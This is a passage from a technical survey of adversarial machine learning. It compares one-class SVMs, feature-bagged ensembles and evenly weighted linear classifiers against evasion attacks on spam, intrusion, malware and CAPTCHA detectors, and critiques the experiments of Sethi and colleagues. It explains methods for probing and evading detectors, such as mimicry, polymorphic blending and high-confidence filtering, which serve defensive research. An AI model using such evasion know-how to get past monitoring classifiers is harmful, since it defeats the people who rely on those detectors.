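Under the vote, an attacker needs fewer than three random probes on average to find an accepted sample to start from, compared with about 512 under the one-class rule, even if the attacker never repeats a probe. The attacker can therefore find the legitimate sample with far fewer probes under the vote, even though the vote's adversarial certainty is only 1/386. The one-class rule loses this advantage if the attacker can get a legitimate sample elsewhere, for example from a personal inbox. Real ensembles weight features unequally and use continuous values, so these probe counts apply only to the toy model.

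### A lower bound on the number of probes

The number of probes an attacker needs depends partly on how many different classifiers the defender might have deployed. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, used this idea to derive a lower bound on the number of probes. In their model, an attacker may move each input only a limited distance, and succeeds by causing at least half as many errors as someone who knew the classifier completely. The query complexity is the smallest number of probes that lets some attacker succeed for at least 99% of the training sets the defender might have drawn.

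Głuch and Urbanke assume a very strong attacker, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the particular training examples and any random choices the algorithm made.

The proof relies on counting. An attacker who sends q probes can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different plans of attack. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers the defender might have. All the plans together then cover at most 2^q × s of them. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

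q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If each plan works against one classifier in 1,024, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least ten probes and may need many more. The one-class rule also has 1,024 possible versions, but the attacker needs hundreds of probes to find the right one because a typical answer reveals so little. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a general relation for attacks on language models, in which the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the bits each answer leaks.

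Głuch and Urbanke use a simple task, in which the two classes lie on two parallel line segments, to show how the learning algorithm affects the number of probes an attacker needs. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary bends around individual examples, so an attacker who learns its shape in one place learns little about its shape elsewhere. The number of probes needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier separates the same data with one straight line, and an attacker can locate that line by finding two points on it through repeated halving, however many training examples the defender used.

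A low query complexity doesn't always mean that a classifier is weak. With enough data, a linear SVM puts its line midway between the segments, too far away for the permitted changes to reach. Its query complexity is then zero because there are no errors for an attacker to cause.

Głuch and Urbanke's rule of thumb is "The higher the entropy of decision boundary the better", where entropy is how much the boundary could vary from the attacker's point of view. The apparent conflict with Sethi and colleagues' preference for less informative models arises because the two groups are protecting different secrets. Sethi and colleagues want to hide how legitimate data are distributed, which Głuch and Urbanke assume the attacker already knows. The lower bound also concerns the effort needed to evade the classifier, not how closely the resulting attacks resemble legitimate data. Even a boundary that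 takes many probes to find can, like the one-class rule, lead every successful attack to a legitimate sample.

### Adversarial margin density

Adversarial certainty is hard to calculate for real data, where features can take many values and legitimate samples are spread out. In their experiments, Sethi and colleagues instead use adversarial margin density (AMD), the share of successful attack samples on which the members of a feature-bagged ensemble trained on the original data disagree strongly.

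AMD adapts the drift detection method from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017). The method counts the inputs in a classifier's margin, the region where its predictions are uncertain. For an ensemble, the margin consists of the inputs on which its members disagree. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) used a similar signal in malware detection and found that an ensemble's prediction is unreliable when enough of its members disagree.

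To calculate AMD, the researchers train a reference ensemble of 50 linear SVMs on the original data, each using a random half of the features. They then take the set A of attack samples that the deployed classifier accepted, and compare the shares of the ensemble's votes for "legitimate" and "malicious":

AMD = (number of samples x in A with |p_legitimate(x) − p_malicious(x)| ≤ 0.5) / (number of samples in A).

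In a reference ensemble of 50 members, a sample counts toward the adversarial margin density (AMD) if between 13 and 37 members vote "legitimate". A high AMD suggests that the attacker has imitated legitimate data on some features but not on others. The reference ensemble can differ from the deployed classifier, so it can use features that the deployed classifier ignores.

To illustrate the measure with the toy model, suppose the reference ensemble has one member for each of the 252 possible sets of five features, and each member votes with the majority of its five. The members then disagree strongly only about inputs with four, five or six 1s. If an attacker picks at random from the inputs each rule accepts, the AMD is 0.66 for the single feature, 0.54 for the majority vote, 0.19 for the random five and 0 for the one-class rule around the legitimate sample.

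The same example shows a flaw in AMD, which depends on the size of the gap between the votes but not on which side is ahead. The single-feature rule accepts 512 inputs, and 176 of them don't count towards AMD. Of these, 130 have at least seven features set to 1, so they resemble the legitimate sample. The other 46 have three 1s or fewer. The reference ensemble votes heavily against them and a defender could easily catch them, yet they lower AMD just as much as the good imitations do. AMD can therefore be low whether the attacker imitated almost everything or almost nothing.

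An AMD of zero does not prove data nullification. An attack can also have a low AMD if its samples land far from the training data, on the side of the boundary that the ensemble classifies as legitimate. Sethi and Kantardzic saw a related effect in a test with artificial data. When both features shifted at once, the classifiers' error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of inputs in the margin fell by only 0.05 for an SVM and didn't change for an ensemble. A direct comparison of the feature distributions detected the shift. Sethi and Kantardzic considered such shifts rare in practice and recommended specialised detectors for them, but an attacker may cause one deliberately. The attack samples would then have an AMD near zero without resembling legitimate data, and the defender could retrain a classifier to separate them.

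AMD also leaves out failed attacks, so it has to be read alongside the effective attack rate. If only one of 2,000 attack samples got through and the ensemble's members agreed on it, the AMD would be zero, even though the classifier had blocked the other 1,999.

Calculating AMD requires knowing which inputs are attacks, so it can be measured in experiments but can't be used as a live alarm. A defender watching real traffic sees only the overall share of inputs in the margin. Suppose 5% of legitimate inputs fall there, and attacks with an AMD of 0.6 make up 10% of the traffic. The overall share rises to 10.5%, which the defender may notice. If the attacks had an AMD of 0.05, the share would stay at 5% no matter how many got through.

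## Why a tight one-class boundary leads attackers to legitimate data

In the ten-feature toy model, the one-class rule accepts only the legitimate sample, so every successful attack copies it exactly. A real one-class classifier must also accept new legitimate inputs that differ slightly from its training data, so its boundary leaves some room around that data. The less room it leaves, the more closely a successful attack must resemble legitimate data.

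### The one-class support vector machine

To test this, Sethi and colleagues used a one-class SVM, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) described in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. The designer chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, and training tries to find a simple region that excludes a new legitimate input with probability at most ν.

An ordinary SVM puts a boundary between two classes. The one-class version has no second class, so it separates the training samples from the origin instead. It first maps each sample x_i to a point Φ(x_i) in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a closed curve around the original data. With n training samples, the task is to minimise

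½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) × Σ ξ_i

subject to w·Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every sample. Here w sets the direction of the boundary, ρ helps set its distance from the origin, and ξ_i measures how far sample i falls on the wrong side. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin and towards the data. The last term penalises leaving samples outside.

Nobody has to compute Φ, because the solution depends only on how similar the inputs are to one another. A common measure of similarity is

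k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A higher γ makes it fall faster. The classifier accepts an input x if

Σ α_i k(x_i, x) ≥ ρ,

that is, if its weighted similarity to the training samples reaches a threshold. Training sets the weights α_i, and the samples with weights above zero are the support vectors.

The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). With 1,000 training samples and ν = 0.1, the maximum weight is 0.01, so at least 100 samples must be support vectors. Every sample outside the boundary gets the maximum weight, so at most 100 can be outside. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) likewise interprets ν = 0.1 to mean that the model may reject up to 10% of its training samples and that at least 10% become support vectors.

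Raising ν tightens the boundary but makes the classifier reject more legitimate users. Setting ν very low can make training slow and the model too sensitive to noise if the data contain many outliers, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026).

Sethi and colleagues set both ν and γ to 0.1. Their features ranged from 0 to 1, so such a low γ makes similarity fall slowly with distance. With two features, even opposite corners of the unit square have a similarity of 0.82. The accepted region is then close to a circle, or a sphere with more features, centred among the legitimate samples.

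### Why intrusion detection uses one-class models

A company can easily record its own network traffic but seldom has a labelled collection of attacks on it. In slides on detecting network anomalies, Perdisci (2006) assumed that there is no labelled dataset and that the vast majority of traffic is normal. A one-class model can learn from such data, and because it doesn't need examples of attacks, it may catch ones that nobody has seen before.

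According to *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018), Li and colleagues tested a one-class SVM in 2003 on more than seven weeks of network traffic from a US military research programme. The SVM reached 96% accuracy, the best result in their comparison.

Defenders can also use the model to detect drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tracks changes in the ratio of inputs outside the boundary to inputs inside it. An attack that lands inside the boundary lowers this ratio, which makes the data look more normal.

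### One class against two

Sethi and colleagues compared a one-class SVM, trained on legitimate samples, with a linear SVM trained on both classes. They tested each against the anchor points attack, which adds noise to accepted inputs and then blends them.

Two of the three datasets were artificial, with either two or ten features. In both, legitimate values clustered around 0.75 on every feature and malicious values around 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The third was the CAPTCHA data, with 1,886 samples.

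Besides the effective attack rate (EAR) and the adversarial margin density (AMD), the researchers introduced a measure called data leakage. They trained a one-class SVM on the legitimate samples and counted how many attack samples it accepted. A high value should mean that the attacks lie close to the legitimate data. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

| Dataset | Defender's model | Training accuracy | EAR | Data leakage | AMD |
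|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | One-class | 97.4% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Artificial, 2 features | Two-class | 100% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Artificial, 10 features | One-class | 97.6% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Artificial, 10 features | Two-class | 100% | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| CAPTCHA | One-class | 96.4% | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 |
| CAPTCHA | Two-class | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

On average, the one-class model cut the EAR by 0.46 and raised data leakage by 0.49. Sethi and colleagues conclude that such a model is harder to get past but leads any attacker who succeeds straight to the legitimate data, resulting in data nullification.

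### How well the figures support the conclusion

The three leakage figures for the one-class models are hard to interpret. Sethi and colleagues report the same settings for the SVM that measures leakage as for the one-class SVM they attacked. If the two models also shared their training data, they would classify every sample the same way. Leakage would then equal the EAR if it counts all attack samples, or 1 if it counts only the successful ones. The reported figures match neither. With ten features, the defender's model rejected 96% of the attack samples, yet leakage was 0.67. On the CAPTCHA data, it accepted 88%, yet leakage was only 0.23. Sethi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the leakage figures deserve little weight.

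The leakage figures are more useful for the two-class models, because the model used to measure leakage differs from the defender's. They show that few of the attacks on a linear SVM landed among the legitimate samples, although nearly all of them evaded detection.

Every one-class model has an AMD of 0, but on the artificial data this follows from the geometry, so it doesn't show that the attacker learned every feature by probing. The accepted region is a small sphere around the legitimate cluster, well away from the midpoint between the classes, where the reference ensemble's members start to disagree. Any input inside the sphere would therefore count as an undetectable imitation, including one that an attacker hit by accident. The zeros confirm only that the accepted region is small and in the right place.

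In the two-class results for the CAPTCHA data, the attacks had a low AMD but didn't resemble legitimate data. Only 14% of the successful attacks made the reference ensemble disagree strongly, but leakage was 0.01, so almost none fell inside a one-class boundary around the legitimate data. A defender would miss most of these attacks with the ensemble alone, but would catch them by adding a one-class model.

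The choice of datasets also limits the conclusion. Sethi and colleagues left out the phishing data and two sets of handwritten digits because they couldn't train an accurate one-class model on them, which left only one real dataset. On it, the supposedly restrictive model let through 88% of attacks, compared with 99% for the linear SVM, so it wasn't very hard to evade. By the leakage figure, it wasn't very revealing either. The comparison changed both the number of classes and the shape of the boundary, which was closed for the one-class model and flat for the two-class model. A two-class SVM with a curved boundary would have helped to separate these effects.

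### Why 96% of the attacks failed

The attack's settings, rather than the tight boundary, probably explain much of the low EAR of 0.04 with ten features. While searching, the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.1 to every feature. With two features, a typical step is about 0.14 long, which is about the radius of a circle that holds 90% of the legitimate samples. With ten features, the typical step grows to 0.32, but the radius only to about 0.26.

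By a rough calculation, a legitimate sample with this much noise added would stay inside the boundary about half the time with two features and less than a tenth of the time with ten. The observed EARs were similar, at 0.56 and 0.04. So the attack failed mostly because its steps were too large.

An attacker who noticed this could take smaller steps. The attacker could also stop adding noise once a few inputs had passed, and blend those inputs instead. Nearly all the blends would pass because the accepted region is almost a sphere, and therefore convex. Such a tight boundary protects the defender mainly until the attacker finds a first accepted input.

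Finding that input by chance is very hard with many features. In the two-feature data, the circle covers about 6% of the square, so an attacker needs around 17 random probes on average to land inside it. With ten features, fewer than one random probe in 100,000 would land in the sphere. An attacker limited to a normal number of probes would need to get a legitimate sample another way.

This weakens the claim that the boundary leads attackers to legitimate data, because attackers who need a legitimate sample to start already know roughly where the data are. They can still learn from the classifier's answers how far they may stray from that sample. The claim holds best for data with few features, or for a boundary loose enough that random probes sometimes land inside it but tight enough that any accepted probe closely resembles legitimate data.

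### When rare, well-disguised attacks are worse

A defender has to weigh how many attacks get through against how long they go unnoticed. Suppose attackers send the same number of inputs every day, each success does the same harm, and the harm stops when the defender finds and fixes the problem. The one-class model then leads to more total harm only if attacks on it go unnoticed long enough to outweigh their lower success rate.

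With the ten-feature EARs, the disguised attacks would have to stay hidden about 25 times as long (0.99 divided by 0.04). If the defender of a two-class model recovered in a day, they would have to go unnoticed for more than three weeks. The factor is only 1.6 for the two-feature data and 1.1 for the CAPTCHA data, so in those cases even a short delay in detection would cancel the benefit of the tighter boundary.

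The absolute number of disguised attacks, meaning those that lie among the legitimate data, also matters. If an attacker sends 2,000 samples against the ten-feature models, about 80 pass the one-class model and about 1,980 pass the two-class model. If leakage is a share of all attack samples, roughly 200 of the 2,000 sent against the two-class model are disguised, which is more than the total number of attacks that pass the one-class model. For the two-feature and CAPTCHA data, almost no disguised attacks pass the two-class model, fewer than the total that pass the one-class model.

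All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. Once an attacker can reliably get past the tight boundary, attacks are no longer rare, and they are still well disguised. Sethi and colleagues' argument is strongest in this situation, where the boundary no longer prevents these attacks and the defender can't retrain.

The kind of harm also matters. Spam does its damage one message at a time, so a filter that recovers quickly can fail often without much harm. An intruder who steals a database needs to get in only once, and detecting the intrusion a week later won't bring the data back. A boundary that delays the first success is more useful for such a system, even if the eventual attack is harder to recognise.

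### Attackers who copied normal behaviour

Researchers in intrusion detection had shown years earlier that attackers can imitate what a detector has learned is normal. Wagner and Soto (2002) called this a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They studied pH, a program that records an application's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. During training, pH stores every sequence of six consecutive calls. Later, it treats sequences it hasn't stored as signs of an attack.

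Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server over two days and confirmed that it detected a known attack. They then wrote a program to search for a disguised version, padded with harmless calls so that every run of six calls would look familiar. No such version existed, because three of the attack's calls never occurred in the normal data. Wagner and Soto changed the attack so that it did similar damage without those three calls, and the program found a version that caused no mismatches. They checked the sequence with a separate tool but didn't build a working attack from it.

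They also state when mimicry is possible. Let A be the set of sequences that the detector accepts and M the set that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap. A tighter boundary makes A smaller. This may force attackers to imitate legitimate data more closely, as Sethi and colleagues warn, but it may also leave no overlap. In the experiment, the boundary ruled out the original attack, and the attacker had to settle for a different one. That change might be a problem for an attacker with one particular goal, though not for an indiscriminate one.

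Fogla, Sharif and colleagues did something similar with network traffic in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). Their main target was PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. The attacker watches normal traffic to the victim, builds a copy of the profile with the same learning method, and disguises the attack so that its byte frequencies match. The copied profile stabilized after 8 to 40 packets, depending on packet length and on whether PAYL counted single bytes or pairs. *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* (Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee, 2004), from the same university, had tested three anomaly detectors on a worm that copied normal traffic, and none could detect it reliably.

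Fogla and colleagues also varied PAYL's strictness. With the shortest packets and single-byte counts, the attacker had to spread the attack over 5 packets when PAYL flagged one normal packet in 10,000, and over 17 when it flagged one in ten. The stricter setting made the attack larger and slower but didn't prevent it, and it increased false alarms a thousandfold.

These studies independently support the claim that detectors that define normal behaviour narrowly push attackers to imitate it, and the imitations can be very good. But neither study's attacker relied on accept and reject answers to learn what was normal. Fogla and colleagues' attacker observed traffic directly, and Wagner and Soto expected an attacker to examine other machines with the same software.

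The imitations also matched legitimate traffic only on the features that the detectors measured. PAYL counts bytes without interpreting them, so Fogla and colleagues expected detectors that analyse the structure of the content to catch the same attacks. They also suggested combining several models with independent features, or choosing at random which byte pairs to count, which resembles later detectors with secret keys. Perdisci's slides also propose combining several one-class classifiers. A defender with additional features can thus recover from an attack that the deployed detector cannot distinguish from legitimate traffic, which is the main idea behind Sethi and colleagues' proposal.

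### One-and-a-half-class systems

A defender can get a closed boundary and still train on malicious examples. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) proposes a system that scores each input with three classifiers: a two-class SVM, a one-class SVM trained on legitimate samples, and another trained on malicious samples. A fourth model, also a one-class SVM, learns which combinations of the three scores are normal for legitimate inputs and rejects the rest.

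The two-class SVM should keep accuracy high when nobody is attacking, and the one-class models should catch inputs unlike anything in the training data. An attacker who pushes the two-class score far onto the legitimate side of the boundary may still fail, because no real legitimate input produces such a score together with the two one-class scores.

The researchers tested the design on 5,000 emails with 500 word features and on 2,000 PDF files described by 114 keywords. For the PDF files, the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing objects can break a file. The researchers measured how much spam or malware each classifier caught while misclassifying no more than 1% of legitimate inputs. Some attackers knew everything about the classifier, while others had to build a copy from a dataset a fifth of the size.

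On spam, the combined system did about as well as the two-class SVM when there was no attack, while the one-class SVMs did very badly. As the attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply and the combined system's fell more slowly. On the PDF files, the one-class SVMs beat the two-class SVM once the attacker added enough keywords, and the combined system beat both. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) later used the design to distinguish manipulated images from untouched ones.

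Biggio and colleagues' one-and-a-half-class system addresses the inaccuracy of one-class models, which had forced Sethi and colleagues to drop several datasets, but it doesn't address their main objection. It deliberately encloses the legitimate data more tightly, so the attacks that get through should again resemble legitimate inputs. Biggio and colleagues measured how many attacks their system caught, not how closely the missed attacks resembled the legitimate data. Their attackers also started from a particular malicious input and could change only a limited number of features, so most could never have reached the middle of the legitimate data. Measuring leakage for a one-and-a-half-class system under an indiscriminate attack would be a fairer test of the two positions than comparing a one-class SVM with a linear one.

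### Robust neural networks and their training data

Research on neural networks has found a similar conflict between resisting evasion and protecting the training data. Many defences train a network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance of a training example. The designer wants slight changes to leave the answer unchanged for all inputs, but can enforce this only around the training examples, which then have more influence on the model.

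In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether this reveals who is in the training data. They used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, for example, a record's presence in the training set shows that the person was a patient there.

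The researchers compared ordinary networks with networks trained under six defences, all of which made membership inference easier. Three of the defences generate attacks during training and teach the network to resist them. The other three compute a limit on the damage that any small change to an input could do. The attacker's advantage is twice the difference between the attack's accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing, so an accuracy of 55% gives an advantage of 0.1. Compared with undefended networks, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on face images, 3.5 times on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and twice on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

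The likely reason is that the robust networks fitted their training examples much better than new ones. One robust CIFAR10 network classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 87% of new images, compared with 100% and 95% for an undefended network. A wider gap makes training examples easier to recognise from the network's responses.

Song and colleagues' attacker saw the network's confidence in each possible label, while the one in Sethi and colleagues' experiments saw only whether an input was accepted or rejected. The first attacker also already had the record and wanted only to know whether the network had trained on it. Someone trying to evade a spam filter doesn't much need to know this, because any message that looks legitimate will do, whether or not it was in the training set. Song and colleagues' experiments therefore support the general point that a closer fit to the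 training examples can expose them, but they don't show that a robust network helps attackers produce better imitations.

An attacker who copies a one-class SVM's model file gets some of the legitimate training data without having to probe the classifier. The acceptance rule compares each input with the support vectors, which are training samples, so the deployed model has to store them. With ν = 0.1, they make up at least a tenth of the training set.

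## Why voting over many features does not keep them secret

A tight one-class boundary forces an attacker to match legitimate data on every feature. The attacker needs a less complete match to pass a feature-bagged ensemble, because an input passes if most members accept it. Designers still prefer such ensembles to classifiers that rely on a few informative features, because a spammer could guess and disguise those features.

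### Spreading the weight

In 2009, Kołcz and Teo proposed making a linear classifier's weights more even, so that an attacker has to change more features. One of their methods trains several linear classifiers on the same examples, gives each a random subset of the features, and averages the weights. Some subsets lack the strongest features, so the classifiers trained on them rely more on weaker ones. Another method scales each feature down according to its importance in a first classifier.

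Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, pointed out that the averaging method is very similar to feature bagging. They were sceptical of the usual argument for ensembles, that an attacker has to fool several classifiers instead of one, because nobody had supported it with clear evidence. A study of biometric systems that check several traits had also found that faking a single trait could be enough to fool them. Biggio and colleagues thought more even weights were a better reason to expect ensembles to help.

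For example, a spam filter might look for five suspicious words, add up the weights of those it finds, and block the email if the total is at least 0.5. A spammer's message contains all five words, so its total is 1.

| Weights of the five words | Words the spammer must remove | Word combinations accepted, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 16 |

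With uneven weights, removing the first word lowers the total to 0.4, but the spammer has to remove three words to lower it that far when the weights are even.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derived a general bound from this idea. If f is the classifier's score and an attacker turns the malicious input x into x′ by changing K yes-or-no features, then

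(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_K|) / K ≤ |w₁|,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights in order of size, largest first. On average, a change can't lower the score by more than the largest weight. If the sizes of d weights add up to 1, the largest is at least 1/d, and it equals 1/d only when all the weights are the same size. In the example, the spammer has to lower the total by more than 0.5, which takes at least three changes if each is worth 0.2.

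Demontis and colleagues therefore trained a linear SVM as usual but set an upper and a lower limit on every weight.

### Fifteen changes instead of two

The researchers tested the idea on Drebin, a detector that examines an Android app's code and requested permissions without running the app. They used data from 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, described by 10,000 yes-or-no features. They compared an ordinary linear SVM, an SVM with limited weights, and an average of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 80% of the examples and half of the features. Each classifier was allowed to misclassify 1% of harmless apps.

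The largest weight was about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the averaged ensemble and 0.5 for the SVM with limited weights. The strongest simulated attacker knew all the weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first. Lowering the detection rate to 60% took two changes for the ordinary SVM and 15 for the SVM with limited weights. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although the actual ratio is 7.5. Limiting the weights reduced accuracy only a little. Without an attack, the averaged ensemble detected the most malware, over 96%, and the other two classifiers detected slightly less.

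Fifteen changes can be a serious obstacle for an attacker whose malware has to keep working. The attacker can safely request an extra permission or add code that never runs. But the app may need its existing permissions, and a mistake in hiding a call to a system function can crash it.

The researchers also simulated attackers who didn't know the classifier and made their malware resemble harmless apps, starting with the features that differed most in frequency. Each change helped these attackers less, but after many changes the malware and the harmless apps had such similar features that, in the researchers' view, no learning method could have separated them well. This is data nullification, though Demontis and colleagues don't use the term. They blamed the choice of features, and more even weights don't improve that choice.

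### Choosing features with attackers in mind

A designer can also consider attackers when deciding which features to use. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, choose the set of features that maximises

G + λS,

where G is accuracy without an attack, S is the average number of changes needed to disguise a malicious input, and λ determines how much S counts. Their program adds or removes one feature at a time. For every candidate, it trains a classifier and simulates attacks on it to estimate S.

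On spam, the method was about as accurate as ordinary feature selection when there was no attack, and it detected significantly more spam when the attacker could change up to 20 words. But with 20 changes, almost all of the spam still got through, even when the attacker had only a substitute classifier to practise on. The method also did better on malicious PDF files, but those results varied more and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

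The PDF attackers could add keywords but not remove them, so the method mainly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files over those typical of legitimate files, which are easy to add. This may protect better than even weights because it depends on what attackers can do.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evenness of a classifier's weights predicts how hard it is to evade. They used a score that is 1 if all weights are the same size and 0 if one feature has all the weight. The two filters in the example above would score 1 and 0.5. Across 200 linear classifiers, the correlation between this score and the number of changes needed to evade the classifier was almost zero.

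One likely reason is that the score doesn't depend on the data. If most spam contained only three of the five words, its total under even weights would be 0.6, and removing any one word would get it past the filter. The test means a designer can't assume a classifier with even weights is hard to evade, but it doesn't refute Demontis and colleagues, who measured evasion directly.

Li and Vorobeychik studied a different way around a filter in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). An attacker may be able to replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, for example by writing "cash" instead of "money" or by misspelling a word. If the filter checks only one of the two features, the attacker can evade it with very little effort. The fewer features a filter uses, the more such substitutes it ignores. In tests with four kinds of classifier, the lowest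 error usually required more features under attack than without one.

They proposed two remedies. The simpler one treats all the interchangeable words as a single feature, which is present if any of them appears. The other models the problem as a game in which the defender chooses a linear classifier and each attacker responds with the disguise that takes the least effort, up to a limit. A program trains the classifier, works out the attackers' responses, retrains the classifier to account for them, and repeats. The simpler remedy did well on one collection of emails and relatively poorly on another, while the game-based one beat the alternatives on all three datasets. When the attackers could send more probes, the game-based classifier used more features.

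Both studies conflict with Sethi and colleagues' advice to leave informative features out of the deployed model, at least where attackers want to preserve a particular message. But neither study tests the patient attacker Sethi and colleagues have in mind. In Li and Vorobeychik's main comparisons, for example, attackers could send only five or ten probes.

### Why the accepted region stays as large

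All these gains apply only against an attacker who starts with a particular malicious input and wants to change it as little as possible. An indiscriminate attacker can submit any word combination that the example filter accepts, and the filter accepts 16 of the 32 combinations with either set of weights.

The numbers are equal because the filter accepts exactly half of the combinations for any positive weights that add up to 1, as long as no total is exactly 0.5. Switching every word in a combination from present to absent, or the reverse, changes its total from t to 1 − t, so each combination below 0.5 has a partner above 0.5. Similarly, when features are continuous between 0 and 1, a flat boundary through the centre of the feature space leaves half of the space on its legitimate side. More even weights tilt the boundary without shrinking that region.

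Real boundaries don't have to pass through the centre, so Sethi and colleagues compared the two designs experimentally. One defender used a single linear SVM, trained with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. The other used a feature-bagged ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. They ran the anchor points attack against both defenders on five datasets: artificial data, the CAPTCHA data, descriptions of phishing and legitimate web pages, and two sets of handwritten digits.

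The effective attack rate (EAR) differed by only about 0.01 on average, so the vote gave almost no extra protection. This doesn't contradict the Android experiment, because the number of changed features limited the attacker there, but it doesn't matter to an anchor points attacker as long as the input is accepted.

Digit recognition isn't a security task, so the researchers treated one digit as legitimate and the other as malicious (0 against 8, and 7 against 1). These datasets show how the attack works on different kinds of data, but they provide little evidence of what real attackers can do.

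### The high-confidence attack on the ensemble

An ensemble can accept an input that looks legitimate on only some of the features. A defender who keeps a reference ensemble may then see its members disagree and suspect an attack. In this respect, voting initially seems better than a one-class boundary, where every successful attack ends up close to the legitimate data.

Sethi and colleagues' high-confidence filter is meant to remove this advantage. The attacker trains another feature-bagged ensemble on the defender's answers to the probes and keeps only the accepted inputs on which nearly all of the ensemble's members agree. This filter is possible because the defender's vote depends on many features. Each of the attacker's models uses half of the features, and almost any half helps to predict the vote, so each model can learn which values of its features go with acceptance. If the defender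 used only one feature, the models without it would have little to learn from.

The table shows the results for the feature-bagged ensemble, averaged over 30 runs. A low adversarial margin density (AMD) means the reference ensemble seldom disagreed strongly.

| Dataset | Number of features | EAR, plain attack | EAR, high-confidence attack | AMD, plain attack | AMD, high-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
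| Artificial | 10 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Phishing | 46 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 16 | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The filter lowered AMD by 0.38 on average without making the attacks less successful. The inputs it keeps tend to lie well inside the accepted region, so they still pass after the attacker adds noise and blends them. (Elsewhere in the same paper, the EAR for this attack ranges from 0.98 to 1, a difference too small to matter.)

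Sethi and colleagues conclude that a defender would completely miss the attacks on the artificial and CAPTCHA data. The phishing and digit attacks would be harder to hide, since the reference ensemble still disagreed strongly about roughly one in five of them. That may be too many for an attacker who plans to send thousands of inputs.

### How much the experiment proves

The test favours the attacker because it uses three nearly identical ensembles. The defender's model, the attacker's filter and the reference ensemble that measures AMD each consist of 50 linear SVMs with a random half of the features. The main difference is that the attacker's filter is trained on labelled probes and the other two on the original data.

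The thresholds also help the attacker. The filter requires 45 of the 50 models to agree, but a sample counts towards AMD only if between 13 and 37 members of the reference ensemble vote "legitimate". A sample that gets 45 votes from the attacker's models can therefore get seven fewer from the reference ensemble and still not count. An alarm that used other kinds of models or different features might catch more of these attacks, but Sethi and colleagues didn't test this.

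A low AMD also doesn't prove that the attacks resemble legitimate data. In the artificial data, an input with all ten features at their maximum of 1 would almost certainly get a unanimous "legitimate" vote, but it would be more than twice as far from the centre of the legitimate cluster as a typical one-class boundary allows. The high-confidence filter would keep this input, although a defender could easily block it with a one-class model.

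Sethi and colleagues could have checked for such inputs by measuring data leakage, at least on the artificial and CAPTCHA data, where they had already measured it for the plain attack. Without those figures, the experiment shows that attackers can avoid disagreement within the ensemble, but not that their inputs fall among the legitimate samples.

It's also unclear how much of the leakage is due to the vote, because the comparison with the single linear SVM covers EAR but not AMD. If the high-confidence attack lowered AMD just as much against the single SVM, the number of features in the vote would not be the cause.

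Finally, the simulated attacker can give every feature any value, which is less realistic for Android apps and PDF files than for mouse movements. The high-confidence attacker needs to look legitimate on most features, so being unable to change even a modest share of them could seriously hinder it. Attacking real files and measuring AMD afterwards would show how large this effect is.

### Whether combining classifiers makes probing harder

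How hard it is for an attacker to extract the information in a vote depends on how the defender combines the members. Averaging the weights of linear classifiers, as Kołcz and Teo did, produces another linear classifier. An attacker can then use Lowd and Meek's method unchanged to measure the weights of continuous features one by one. More even weights make the attacker change more features, but they don't hide the direction in which to change them.

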